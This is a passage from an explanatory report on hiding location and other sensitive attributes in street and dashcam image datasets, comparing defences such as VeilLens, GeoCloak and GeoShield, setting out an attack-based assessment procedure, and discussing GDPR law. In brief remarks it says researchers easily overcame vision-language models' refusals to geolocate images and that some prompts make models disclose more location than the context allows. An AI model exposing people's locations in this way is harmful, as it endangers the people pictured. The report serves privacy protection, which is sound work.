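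### Keeping only what one task needs

The most direct approach is to hide every pixel that the task can do without. Adversarial masking does this by training three models together. A masking model chooses which pixels to hide, a task model looks for cars in what remains, and an attacker model tries to predict the sensitive attribute from the same pixels. Training adjusts the masking model to minimise

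task error − λ × attacker error,

where λ sets how much privacy counts. At λ = 0 there is no reason to hide anything, and at a very high λ the best mask hides the whole picture.

For a car detector, a good mask might keep the cars and a strip of road around them and turn everything else grey. This protection is strong because no later model can recover a roof from a grey patch. The cars still reveal a little, such as which side of the road people drive on.

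However, the masked picture is useful only for detecting cars, because the mask removed pixels needed to train a lane-marking or segmentation model. The owner would have to make a new mask for each task, and an attacker could combine several masked copies, as with the two copies of the nurse's picture. Masking therefore works best when the owner is sure that the images will serve only one task.

### Misleading the model that locates the image

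Other methods keep the whole picture but change it slightly to confuse models that infer where it was taken. GeoShield (2025) changes each pixel by at most 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. It has no access to the internals of commercial models such as GPT-5, so it searches for changes that disturb the geographic information in the features of three open models that match pictures with text. The same changes are intended to disturb commercial models too.

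Jin and colleagues compared GeoShield with VeilLens and several other protections. The table gives the share of the 500 Cityscapes images that two models placed within each distance of their true location. The last column, measured on 100 of the images, shows how much of the picture each method altered.

| Protection | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.5 km | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10 km | GPT-5.2, 0.5 km | GPT-5.2, 10 km | Pixels changed |
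|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2% | 74.4% | 11.4% | 39.8% | 0% |
| Text blurred | 37.6% | 70.0% | 9.8% | 36.2% | 0.5% |
| MM-PGD, an older perturbation method | 30.4% | 60.8% | 8.8% | 31.4% | 61.3% |
| Random noise | 28.0% | 57.8% | 4.0% | 19.8% | 9.8% |
| GeoShield | 25.2% | 49.8% | 6.4% | 24.8% | 99.3% |
| GPT-Image-2, an image editor told to hide the location | 17.4% | 38.2% | 4.8% | 17.0% | 99.8% |
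| VeilLens | 14.6% | 36.4% | 1.2% | 11.0% | 19.7% |

GeoShield did only slightly better than random noise against Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.5 km, and worse than the noise against GPT-5.2. The noise replaced one pixel in ten with a value from a blurred copy. Pictures with the noise scored 0.96 for similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.85 for GeoShield. Much of GeoShield's effect on these models may therefore come from making the pictures harder to read.

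Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, make their changes inside a diffusion model, an image generator that builds a picture by removing noise step by step. The method works like this:

1. The diffusion model converts the photograph into a compact code and partly covers it with noise.
2. As the model rebuilds the picture, GeoCLIP, an open model that matches pictures with GPS coordinates, scores how well the unfinished picture fits a false location, such as the capital of Australia.
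3. The software nudges the code towards a better fit, with penalties for adding speckle or shifting edges.

The new method worked well on everyday photographs from Luo and colleagues' Californian collection. GPT-5 placed 19.1% of the unprotected pictures within 1 km of their true location, compared with 10.0% of those protected by GeoShield and 2.3% of those protected by the new method. With the new method, GPT-5 still placed 33.2% within 25 km, down from 59.3% without protection.

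The gains were smaller on the Street View pictures, which are closer to dashcam images. GPT-5's success rate within 1 km fell from 5.1% to 2.0%. The percentages imply about 100 pictures, so this is a drop from five pictures to two. Within 25 km, the success rate fell from 20.2% to 14.1%.

An attacker can also try to remove such changes. Wang and colleagues tested a cleaning method that adds noise to a picture and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. Before cleaning, Claude Opus 4.5 could not place any protected picture within 1 km of where it was taken. After cleaning, it placed 13.3% of them within that distance, compared with 20.0% of unprotected pictures cleaned the same way. GPT-5's average error on protected pictures fell from 194 km to 50 km. Resizing and compressing the pictures, as social media sites do, had less effect.

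Small changes do even less to hide the country, so Wang and colleagues offer an optional step that repaints houses, trees and other plants. After this step, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country for 52% of the Street View pictures, down from 92%. Ordinary repainting, without guidance from GeoCLIP, lowered this to 37% but altered the scenes more.

### Finding and repainting the cues

VeilLens edits the cues themselves, in a loop:

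1. GPT-5 lists the visible clues and labels each one as pointing to a country, a city or a street. It also separates the details that give the location away from harmless ones, such as a sign's colour.
2. An object detector finds each clue from a short description, and another model traces its outline.
3. An image generator repaints the area inside the outline. A depth map, which records how far away each part of the scene is, helps keep the layout the same.
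4. GPT-5 tries to locate the edited picture. If it still can, the software covers the clues it has already handled and searches the rest of the picture for more, including in enlarged crops.

Users choose how precise a location to reveal and can reject any edit. The detector found the right object for about 89% of the clues, so it would have missed roughly one in nine in the first round.

VeilLens had the lowest figures in the table, but its lead over GPT-Image-2 was small. At 0.5 km the difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 14 images out of 500, which could be due to chance, and the two were almost equal against Gemini 3 Flash. The advantage of VeilLens for a dataset owner is that it left about 80% of the pixels unchanged, so most of the existing labels should still fit, whereas GPT-Image-2 redrew nearly everything.

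More rounds of editing gave more protection. In a separate run on 100 images, an attacker placed 52% of the images within 10 km of their true location before editing, 29% after one round, 19% after two and 15% after three. The edits usually covered less than a tenth of the image, but in some street scenes the remaining clues were façades, shopfronts and the road layout, and the edits grew to cover them. Segmentation and lane-marking models have to learn from those parts.

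The protection also depends on how well the defender's model spots clues. The attacking model, Gemini 3 Flash, placed 51% of 100 unprotected images within 1 km of their true location. That fell to 13% when Jin and colleagues used GPT-5 as the defender, but only to 24% with the weaker Qwen3.5-122B. Attackers can also switch to better models after the owner releases the edited pictures.

### Adding a false cue

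Removing one clue is often not enough, as the Cleveland picture showed. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GeoCloak* on 172 social-media-style pictures from Luo and colleagues' collection. Their software has OpenAI's o3 list the clues and picks one to edit. It makes three versions of the picture, with the clue removed, replaced or joined by a misleading one, and keeps the version that moves o3's guess farthest. The table shows how often o3 then named the right city and street.

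| Change to the picture | Right city | Right street |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.64% | 13.37% |
| Clue covered with a white patch | 25.41% | 9.82% |
| Clue removed and repainted | 22.13% | 11.86% |
| Clue replaced | 15.39% | 9.25% |
| Misleading clue added | 13.24% | 4.86% |
| The version that moved o3's guess farthest | 9.35% | 3.14% |

Adding a false clue worked much better than removing a true one. In one example, a plaque bearing a Spanish name moved the model's answer from Columbus, Ohio, to Coral Gables, Florida. Removing the shop sign that the model had mainly relied on did not change its answer.

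The rule for choosing which clue to edit favours small objects. Each clue's score is 0.8 × (1 − its share of the picture) + 0.2 × its relevance to the location. Suppose a street sign fills 1% of the picture and has a relevance of 0.5, and a façade fills 40% and has a relevance of 1. The sign scores 0.89 and the façade 0.68, so the software edits the sign. This keeps the change small but tends to leave revealing buildings in place.

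GeoCloak still reduced accuracy on 600 street-view pictures from 60 cities. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not used in the editing, named the right city for 26.4% of the edited pictures and 67.3% of the originals. People judged 85.4% of the edited pictures and 98.1% of the originals natural.

False clues may suit someone sharing a holiday photograph, but they could harm a driving dataset. An invented road sign is a bad example for a model learning to read signs, and a picture that appears to come from the wrong country could mislead researchers comparing road conditions between countries.

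### Rewriting the whole picture

Some methods aim to produce a new dataset that others can train models on. *Unsafe2Safe* (Dinh and Jin, 2026) uses a vision-language model to flag pictures with private content and describe each one twice, with and without the private details. A language model then turns the safe description into an editing instruction with invented replacement details, and an image editor redraws the picture. No mask limits the editor to the private areas, so it can change a poster or a notice as well as a face.

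Dinh and Jin trained models on the rewritten pictures and tested them on unaltered ones. The table shows the results for recognising 67 kinds of indoor scene. Similarity measures how closely the faces and text in the rewritten pictures match the originals, so lower scores mean more privacy.

| Training pictures | Right scene | Face similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 83.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
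| People replaced by DeepPrivacy2, an earlier method | 84.0% | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| Rewritten from the safe description | 80.7% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Rewritten from the editing instruction | 77.1% | 0.21 | 0.24 |

Replacing only the people did not reduce accuracy here, but it left most of the text readable. Rewriting the picture hid more but made the scenes harder to learn. On Caltech101, where the task is to name the main object, the same rewriting did not reduce accuracy, as expected if the loss depends on how much the task relies on the background.

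A model answered 60.6% of questions about pictures correctly after training on the original pictures and 70.9% after training on rewritten ones, a gain that looks too good. Dinh and Jin suggest that rewriting removes misleading patterns. But captioning got slightly worse on pictures from the same collection, so the gain may be partly due to how the training runs went.

The flagging step caught 97.5% of private pictures in a labelled test set, so about 25 in every 1,000 private pictures would go through unedited. The privacy scores cover faces, text, predicted race and another model's rating of the edit, but none of them measures whether someone could still work out where the picture was taken. All the tasks use labels for the whole picture, such as a caption. A driving dataset has boxes and outlines tied to particular pixels, and an editor that shifts a kerb or a parked car would make those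 labels wrong.

### Removing people

Another option is to remove people from the pictures entirely. *Beyond Anonymization* (Ertan, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) finds each person in a picture, repaints the area as background, and uses an object detector to check which nearby objects are still visible. It then corrects the labels and trains new detectors on the edited pictures.

They tested this on COCO, a general photo collection in which 54% of the training pictures contain people. A detector trained on the originals had an average precision of 0.480. Training on pictures with the people painted out lowered this to 0.420, and leaving out every picture that contained a person lowered it to 0.356. Painting people out therefore reduced precision less than deleting pictures, but about 20% of the people were still detectable, and 35% of the pictures that had contained people still showed at least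 one.

Widening the repainted area by 10 pixels left about 11% of the people detectable and lowered the score to 0.410. It also raised the share of labels lost for other objects from 18% to 22%.

This method removes people, so it cannot produce training data for pedestrian detection, which most driving systems need. It could produce data for a vehicle detector, but Ertan and colleagues leave the buildings and roads in place, so removing people would do little to hide the location.

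### Sanitising for tasks nobody has named

Research on protecting data for unknown tasks began mostly with faces. In *Decouple-and-Sample* (2022), Singh, Garza and colleagues considered a hospital that wants to share face pictures without revealing anyone's age or ethnicity. Other groups might use the pictures for medical diagnosis, locating facial landmarks, or even predicting age, and the hospital cannot list every use in advance.

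Their method, called Sanitizer, first learns from public face pictures to turn each picture into a list of numbers with two parts. One part should hold the sensitive attributes and the other everything else. Four pressures shape the split:

- The two parts together must be enough to rebuild the picture.
- One model must be able to predict the sensitive attributes from the sensitive part.
- An attacker model must fail to predict them from the other part.
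- A penalty discourages any statistical link between the two parts.

The hospital then runs its own pictures through the model and learns the distribution of the sensitive parts with differential privacy. For each picture, it keeps the non-sensitive part, draws a new sensitive part at random, and rebuilds a face. A 70-year-old may come out looking 30, but the collection should have roughly the same mix of ages as before, so a company could still use the collection to learn what age looks like.

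Sanitizer works without a known task but, like censoring, it protects only attributes the owner named in advance. It also needs labelled public images of the same kind. For street images, the owner would have to separate location from the roads and buildings that show it.

*DECO-Bench* (2024) compares several methods for separating sensitive from non-sensitive information, using the same procedure to score each for privacy and utility.

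*PASS* (2025) argues that removal methods based on adversarial training may leave the information in place, because they train a protector against one particular attacker model and the protector may learn only to fool that model. Suppose a feature is +1 for pictures with the attribute and −1 for pictures without it, and the attacker model has learned that +1 means yes. A protector that flips the sign makes this attacker wrong every time, but a new attacker trained on the protected pictures will learn that −1 means yes and identify the attribute perfectly.

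In real training the attacker model keeps learning too, so a simple flip would not work for long. The two models adapt to each other until training stops, and the protector ends up well matched to that one attacker. A stronger model, or one that starts learning after the protection is fixed, may find cues that the first attacker missed. This is consistent with the face experiments of Song and Shmatikov, where a new attacker got past the censoring.

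A score well below what guessing would achieve can be a sign of the same problem. Jin and colleagues asked models to choose which of six relationships described the pairs of people in pictures. The models were right for 68% to 73% of the pairs before VeilLens hid the faces and for only 4% to 6% afterwards. Always answering "professional" would have been right 36% of the time. The low scores show that the models were confused or gave unusable answers, but not that posture, clothing and surroundings no longer revealed anything.

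*PASS* replaces each sample with another real one, chosen at random using learned probabilities. If the substitute is equally likely whatever the original's sensitive attribute, it reveals nothing about that attribute, even to an attacker who knows the probabilities. This would be hard to apply to labelled driving images, because a substitute frame would have its cars in different places.

### When a task needs the cue

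Some cues can be removed without harming the task, but others are useful to both the task and the attacker. Suppose a dataset comes equally from two cities, and the task is to classify lane markings as yellow or white. An attacker can identify the city from roof style 95% of the time and from marking colour 90% of the time, because 90% of the frames in each city have that city's usual colour. The owner repaints the roofs in the images, since the task does not need them. To hide the city further, the owner switches the marking colour, in both the image and its label, in a random share p of the frames.

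If a model reads the colour correctly from an edited frame, its answer matches the real road in a fraction 1 − p of cases. The attacker guesses the city correctly in a fraction 0.9(1 − p) + 0.1p = 0.9 − 0.8p of cases.

| Protection | Colour matches the real road | Attacker names the right city |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95% |
| Roofs repainted | 100% | 90% |
| Roofs repainted, 10% of colours switched | 90% | 82% |
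| Roofs repainted, 25% of colours switched | 75% | 70% |
| Roofs repainted, 50% of colours switched | 50% | 50% |

Repainting the roofs leaves task accuracy unchanged, but it lowers the attacker's accuracy only a little because the markings reveal nearly as much. After that, each point taken from the attacker's accuracy lowers task accuracy by 1.25 points. The owner can reduce the attacker to guessing only by making the colours useless.

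How much removing a cue harms the task depends on what the task needs. If the model only has to find the lines, the owner can paint them all white without any loss. Similarly, repainting a building as a different one with the same outline could hide the place while keeping the pixels labelled "building". This is the best argument for replacing cues instead of erasing them.

### Attackers who know about the defence

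None of the three location defences was tested against an attacker designed to defeat it. Jin and colleagues allow for attackers who know how VeilLens works, but in their tests they asked the models to locate each picture with no hint that it had been edited. Xu and colleagues tested GeoCloak against seven models that were not used in the editing, and leave attackers who adapt to it as an open problem.

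Wang and colleagues went beyond cleaning and compressing the pictures. They also used an agent that can zoom in and search the web, combined the answers of five models, and combined three pictures from the same post. With three pictures, Claude Opus 4.5 placed 11.1% of the protected sets within 1 km and 44.4% within 25 km, compared with 25.0% and 87.5% of the unprotected sets. They call these attacks adaptive, but none was designed specifically against their defence, and they accept that their protection may be weaker against an attack that is.

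An informed attacker could tell a model to give less weight to signs that don't match the buildings, or to look for repainted patches. A better-funded one could run VeilLens, whose code is public, on thousands of street pictures with known coordinates and train a model on the results to locate pictures. At about 1.35 minutes of GPU time per picture, processing 10,000 pictures would take about nine days on one GPU.

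Singh and colleagues assume a strong attacker who has the same public pictures and the method's full parameters, and can therefore make sanitised examples and train a new model on them. They measure leakage by how much better this attacker does than guessing.

### Would a driving model still learn from the edited images?

The location defences have not been tested for their effect on training. Jin and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues mostly measured how good the edited pictures looked. The 25 participants in one study chose the VeilLens version in 71% of sharing decisions. Wang and colleagues also found little change in captions, object recognition and the detection of unsafe content, but they used models that had already been trained. They note that their method can damage small text, which would matter for reading road signs.

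Dinh and Jin, and Ertan and colleagues, trained new models on altered pictures, but they used general photographs. The COCO detection test comes closest, since it uses bounding boxes and includes vehicles. But it measures the effect of removing people, and a car detector might react differently to repainted façades and shop signs.

The computation required is another obstacle for large driving datasets. On one graphics processor, VeilLens would take about 94 days to edit the 100,000 labelled frames of BDD100K and would need one to two million requests to a vision-language model. The method of Wang and colleagues takes about two minutes per picture, or 141 days in all. With a hundred processors, an owner could finish in a day or two, but video would multiply the work. An editor that treats every frame separately might also change the front of a building from one frame to the next.

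## How should a dataset be assessed before it is shared or reused?

Before sharing images, a dataset owner should attack them. This means trying to infer each sensitive attribute with the tools a real attacker would have, and measuring how much better that works than guessing. It is not enough to check that faces and number plates are blurred, or to check one training task, because recipients can use the images for others. The owner could follow these steps:

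1. Describe the likely attackers, including what they already know.
2. List the sensitive attributes without looking at the training task.
3. Try to infer each attribute with the strongest models available.
4. Compare the results with what someone could guess without seeing the images.
5. Repeat the test on groups of images, together with anything already released.
6. Decide whether to release the images, using limits set before the test.
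7. Test again as models improve.

The same steps apply to edited images, since editing often leaves revealing cues behind, and to old datasets that somebody wants to reuse.

### Who the attackers are

The table describes four likely attackers for a hypothetical collection of dashcam clips from volunteer drivers.

| Attacker | Already knows | Tools | Wants to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious stranger | The dataset's documentation | A public vision-language model with web search | The town or street |
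| A driver's former partner | The driver's car, job and usual hours | The same | The driver's new address |
| City inspector | Where residents have complained | A detector trained on the images | Vendors without permits |
| Data broker | Other location records for the same people | A street-view database and many processors | The drivers' names |

The former partner may be the most dangerous of the four, despite having modest tools, because someone who recognises the car's bonnet in one clip can follow that driver through all the others.

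The test should give the models the tools that attackers would use. *GEO-Detective* (2026) presents an agent that adapts its strategy to the difficulty of the image and can run reverse image searches. Such tools can also mislead a model, as they did when Jay and colleagues gave GPT-4o Google Lens results. The dataset's owner should therefore try several set-ups and judge the leakage by the most accurate one.

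### Which attributes to test

Laws on personal data are a good starting point for the list. *PrivLEX* (Baranouskaya and Cavallaro, 2026) takes 131 kinds of personal data from a vocabulary based on the GDPR (General Data Protection Regulation) and two other EU laws. They include religious belief, travel history, disability and home address.

They also built a detector that looks for these concepts in pictures, but it is too unreliable to replace a proper test. They used short, legal-style descriptions to check its image model, CLIP, against 67 attributes that people had labelled. On average, only about 14% of its detections for an attribute were correct. It also confused "residency" with a doctor's medical residency.

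Those labels come from VISPR, a dataset with 68 attributes (the 68th is "safe") that Orekondy and colleagues published in 2017. They began with 104 candidate attributes, merged some and dropped 19, partly because pictures of some, such as iris scans and insurance details, were hard to find. The dataset's 22,167 images came almost entirely from Flickr, and annotators discarded those with mainly non-English text. The list therefore reflects which pictures were available as well as what people want to keep private.

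Orekondy and colleagues asked 305 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how violated they would feel if they accidentally shared each kind of information. About 95% of them lived in the United States or India. Most people ranked the attributes in a similar order, but a minority were especially sensitive about political views, religion or sexual orientation. An average rating would hide the concerns of that minority, who may be harmed most if the information is exposed.

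In *Assessing Visual Privacy Risks in Multimodal AI*, Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2025) call VISPR's list outdated because of newer AI laws and criticise it for not ranking risks clearly. Their own list adds a separate category for pictures of children. VISPR still matters, partly because later researchers keep reusing its images.

These lists all describe facts about individuals, so the owner of a street dataset has to add facts about places and groups, such as a shelter's address, a rare animal's nesting site or the corner where unlicensed vendors stand.

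Some attributes are hard to test because the dataset's owner doesn't know the right answers. Nobody should ask passers-by about their religion to find out whether a model can guess it. The owner can instead test the steps that lead to the guess, such as whether a model can recognise the place of worship in the background and whether the picture shows someone going in.

### Trying to infer them

For each attribute, the owner should ask the model for a definite answer and compare it with the known facts. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* instead asked models whether an attribute could be inferred, partly to avoid refusals. That is a quick way to find images worth testing, but it gives only the model's estimate of the risk, which may not match what that model or another can infer.

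Refusals should not count as protection, since Luo and colleagues easily overcame many of them. The owner should also train a model to predict the attribute on part of the dataset and test it on the rest. The two parts must not share drivers or streets, because such overlap inflated the mapping scores described earlier. Even if all these attacks fail, a different attack might still succeed.

### An example with ten cities

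The numbers in this example are invented. A company has 1,000 dashcam frames from volunteers in ten cities and wants to publish them for vehicle detection. It has promised not to reveal which city any volunteer lives in. City A supplied 300 frames, B 200, C 120, D 100, E 80, F 60, G 50, H 40, I 30 and J 20. The company shows each frame, without metadata, to a strong vision-language model and asks which of the ten cities it comes from.

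| | Frames | Right if the answer is always A | Right with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| City A | 300 | 300 | 210 |
| City B | 200 | 0 | 110 |
| Cities C to I | 480 | 0 | 221 |
| City J | 20 | 0 | 19 |
| All | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 560 (56%) |

Someone who always answers A is right 30% of the time without seeing any images, so the images add 26 percentage points to the model's score of 56%. Comparing the model with a random choice among ten cities, which is right 10% of the time, would overstate how much the images reveal. If 550 of the frames had come from A, anyone who knew the dataset's make-up could name the city about as well as the model without seeing the images.

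The total also doesn't show the risk to small groups. The model recognised 19 of the 20 frames from city J, perhaps because of an unusual church tower. If only two volunteers live in J, identifying the city nearly identifies them.

The 56% comes from 200 drives of five frames each, and frames from one drive look alike. Treating each drive as a single observation gives a margin of error of about 7 points, compared with about 3 if all the frames were independent. Even with the wider margin, the model is well ahead of the 30%.

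An attacker can do better than the table suggests in two ways. The attacker can give the model all five frames from a drive together, in which case it identifies the correct city for 150 of the 200 drives (75%). Always answering A would still be correct for 30%, assuming the drives are spread over the cities like the frames. The attacker can also use only the 250 single frames whose answers the model labels as certain, 235 of which are correct.

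Before the test, the company set a limit that no attack on frames or drives may beat always guessing the most common city by more than 5 points. Attacks on single frames exceed it by 21 points and attacks on drives by 40. The company then repaints signs and shopfronts and tests again. The model scores 41% on frames and 52% on drives, which is still too high.

The company therefore releases neither the images nor their features. It keeps the images on its own server, where approved researchers can train vehicle detectors. Because a trained model can also reveal the mix of cities in its training data, the company tests each detector before it leaves the server.

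The 5-point limit is a judgement about how much risk the volunteers should bear, and it can't be calculated. A different promise would also need a different test. If the company had openly named the ten cities and each volunteer's home city, it would need to protect the volunteer's street instead.

### Earlier releases and later models

The company in the example also has to consider what it has already published, since an attacker could combine differently edited copies of the same frames, as with the nurse's picture. The test should therefore give the attacker every version, along with the labels, timestamps, features and documentation. It should also include data from other sources that an attacker could easily link to the images, such as public street-view pictures of the same roads.

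A test result holds only for the models tested, but people can keep downloaded images and attack them later with stronger models. The owner can estimate how quickly attacks are improving by running the same attack with last year's best model. If the older model had scored 44% in the invented example and the new one 56%, it would be unwise to release images that only just pass today. Good reasons to test again are a stronger model, a new release of related images, a new kind of recipient, and a report that somebody has identified a person or place.

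If a dataset fails a retest, an owner that hosts the images on its own server can stop access the same day. Once people have downloaded copies, the owner can only ask them to delete the images, and many researchers kept using DukeMTMC after its withdrawal. An owner who expects models to improve quickly therefore has a good reason to choose hosted access from the start.

### Can a single score measure the risk?

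*Rethinking Visual Privacy* offers a way to give each picture a privacy score between 0 and 1. It sorts 22 attributes into four levels of severity:

| Level | Meaning | Examples | Attributes | Points each | Score range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identifies a person by itself | Recognisable face, passport | 3 | 330 | 0.711 to 1 |
| 2 | Points to a person or reveals something sensitive | Full name, number plate, religion | 10 | 30 | 0.514 to 0.711 |
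| 3 | Harmless alone, but can identify someone in combination | Age, gender, location | 5 | 5 | 0.292 to 0.514 |
| 4 | Usually harmless | Vehicles, people in the background | 4 | 1 | 0 to 0.292 |

The most severe level in the picture decides the range, and the other attributes decide the position within it:

score = b + (c − b) × √((T − w) / (M − w)),

where b and c are the ends of the range, w is the points for one attribute at that level, T is the picture's total points, and M is the most points a picture at that level could have.

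Suppose a dashcam frame shows clues to its location, someone's activity, a vehicle and people in the background. These are two attributes at level 3 and two at level 4, so T = 12, w = 5 and M = 29. The score is 0.292 + 0.222 × √(7/24), or about 0.41. One recognisable face would raise the score to 0.74. Blurring that face would lower the score by almost half, although the frame's location would be as easy to identify as before.

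The researchers wanted to capture how harmless facts become revealing in combination. They cite the estimate that postal code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of Americans. Yet under their point system, no combination of level 3 and 4 attributes can outweigh a single level 2 attribute. A picture that shows someone's age, gender and location scores about 0.44, while one whose only private detail is a stranger's visible distress, a level 2 attribute, scores 0.51.

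The score also handles location crudely, because one yes-or-no question covers everything from the language on a sign to GPS coordinates. A frame that a model can place on one street may score the same as one it can place only in a country. Attributes at the same level count equally, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. Each score covers a single frame, so it doesn't reflect what a series of frames reveals.

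The labels are uncertain too. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash labelled 6,736 pictures from VISPR, and an attribute counted as present only if both models detected it. As a check, 17 trusted PhD students labelled 65 of the pictures. The students agreed with one another 87.4% of the time, with GPT-5.1 81.5% of the time, and with Gemini 74.6% of the time. For level 3, which includes location, agreement between models and people fell to 57–59%.

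The researchers then tested whether models could judge how severe a picture's privacy leakage was. Without a description of the levels, GPT-5.2 underestimated the score by 0.20 on average and put 32% of the pictures in the right level, compared with 63% when it had the description. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 70%, but it had helped to make the labels. The researchers say that spotting attributes and judging overall severity are different tasks, though shared mistakes could still favour it.

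They also told Gemini to assume that all the faces in 100 pictures were perfectly anonymised. Without the description of the levels, it often gave sensitive scenes, such as medical settings, a score close to zero. A dataset owner who just asks a model whether blurred images are private may be falsely reassured in the same way. The score is better for choosing which pictures people should review first than for deciding whether a dataset is safe to release.

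### Does the sharing fit its setting?

Images can pass every attack test and still be wrong to share. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting where it takes place. The theory describes a flow by the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the kind of information and the conditions under which it is shared.

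Suppose a driver sends an insurer a dashcam clip of a crash for a claim, and the insurer then passes it to a company that trains police software. The clip is the same, but the recipient and the conditions have changed. The driver expected the insurer to use the clip for the claim, so the second transfer breaks the norms of the first. Such a change can still be justified if it serves important interests well enough, but the person proposing it has to make that case.

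The same reasoning applies to images of public streets. A searchable map of food trucks reaches people other than passers-by and gives them a different kind of information. But if researchers film empty roads from their own car and publish the coordinates, their dataset may fail a location test without breaking anyone's expectations.

Norms are harder to measure than a model's accuracy because people disagree about them and a new technology may have none yet. The scenario surveys that Franchi and colleagues recommend are one way to find out what people consider acceptable.

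An owner shouldn't expect vision-language models to follow these norms when an attacker uses them. Yang et al. (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, tested whether 14 models revealed only as much about a photograph's location as its context allowed. The models often revealed too much in sensitive contexts, and some prompts could make them reveal more.

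### When is a picture without a face personal data?

In EU law, a picture can be personal data even if it shows no face. Article 4 of the GDPR covers any information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly, and lists location data as one possible identifier. Under Recital 26, part of the introduction that guides interpretation, one must consider all the means of identification that the data's holder or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time required, the technology available and how it is developing.

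A frame of an empty motorway will rarely relate to anyone. A blurred figure at the door of a recognisable house may well be personal data, because anyone can look up the address. A month of time-stamped clips from one car probably is too, since the clips can reveal where the driver lives. Because the legal test for personal data takes account of technology, a dataset's legal status can change when geolocation becomes cheap, even if the files stay the same. Attack test results are therefore useful legal evidence.

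Whether data is personal also depends on who holds it. A legal commentary on Mondaq traces this approach to the 2016 *Breyer* case, in which the Court of Justice held that an internet address recorded by a website can be personal data for that website if it has legal means of identifying the visitor with the internet provider's help.

The Court of Justice of the EU returned to the question in *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025. An EU body, the Single Resolution Board, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. It replaced identifying details with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Some of the people complained that nobody had told them. According to the *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), coded data is not always personal data for every holder, because the coding may prevent a recipient from identifying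 anyone. But the controller (the organisation that decides how to use the data) has a duty to inform people when it collects their data, and that duty depends on whether the controller can identify them.

Lawyers call this a relative approach (Chiara, 2025, *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*). Under the judgment, a dashcam company that knows its drivers has to tell them who will receive their footage, even if the recipient cannot identify them.

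A laboratory that receives the clips without names might argue that they are not personal data in its hands. This is harder to argue for pictures than for written comments, because the Board kept the key to the codes, whereas a clip contains many clues to who is in it, which the laboratory can read with a vision-language model. The judgment concerned the separate data protection law for EU bodies, but that law defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

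In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a relative test to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. The member states' compromise text of May 2026 deleted that change, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed their final negotiating position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that this position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds standards for coded data. The member states must still negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing GDPR still applies in December 2026.

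### Reuse and inferred sensitive data

Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule (Article 5), an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not reuse it in ways incompatible with them. Article 6 lists factors for judging compatibility, including the link between the original and new purposes, the setting in which the organisation collected the data, and the possible consequences for people. A city that films a junction to time its traffic lights would find it hard to argue that using the footage to train a model to track pedestrians across cameras is compatible.

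Under Article 5 of the GDPR, reusing data for scientific research counts as compatible with the original purpose if the researchers follow the safeguards in Article 89, which include using no more data than necessary and working without identifiable data where possible. This exception covers only compatibility, so researchers still have to protect the data and follow the stricter rules on sensitive data. A company that later turns the dataset into a product must justify its own purpose.

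Those stricter rules are in Article 9, which generally bans processing data that reveals anything in the GDPR's sensitive categories, such as religion or health, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The Court of Justice has read "reveals" broadly:

- In 2022, in a Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, it held that publishing the name of someone's partner can reveal sexual orientation and so counts as sensitive.
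- In 2023, in a case against Meta, it held that the ban can apply whether or not the company wants the sensitive information. If a company collects a mixed set of data that it cannot separate, one sensitive item is enough to bring the whole set under the ban.
- In 2024 it held that online orders for medicines sold only in pharmacies are health data, even if the customer may be buying for someone else.

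The Meta judgment would be severe if applied literally to street images, since a large collection will probably include someone identifiable leaving a mosque or a clinic. However, none of the three cases concerned street images, and regulators' guidance on cameras has been less strict. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in its 2020 guidelines on video devices that footage of a person in a wheelchair is not health data in itself. Footage becomes sensitive when someone uses it to deduce a person's health or other sensitive facts, such as the political opinions of identifiable strikers. A dataset owner can't control what recipients deduce, so relying on this more lenient reading is risky.

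### Cameras, cars and impact assessments

The video guidelines also describe a parking camera that falls outside the GDPR because it is set up to collect no personal data, such as number plates or details that could identify passers-by. For ordinary surveillance footage, the Board expects deletion within a few days in most cases and a stronger justification for keeping it longer than 72 hours. A training dataset kept for years far exceeds these periods and needs its own justification.

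In its 2021 guidelines on connected vehicles, the Board asks for special care with location data because of what journeys reveal about a driver. It recommends processing data inside the vehicle where possible and collecting location only when a service needs it. The guidelines exclude dashcams and other recordings of public places because national laws on filming in public differ. They therefore do not cover the images in driving datasets, although the GDPR still applies.

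Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment before any processing likely to put people at high risk, including large-scale monitoring of public areas and large-scale use of sensitive data. The organisation must describe the processing and its purposes, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. Where appropriate, it should ask the people affected for their views. If a high risk would remain, it must consult the regulator before it starts processing.

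The organisation must also review the assessment when the risk changes, and a large improvement in geolocation models arguably changes it. The seven steps can supply the evidence on risks, but they do not establish whether the collection was necessary. The reform package would also simplify impact assessments, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*.

### Where the place itself is sensitive

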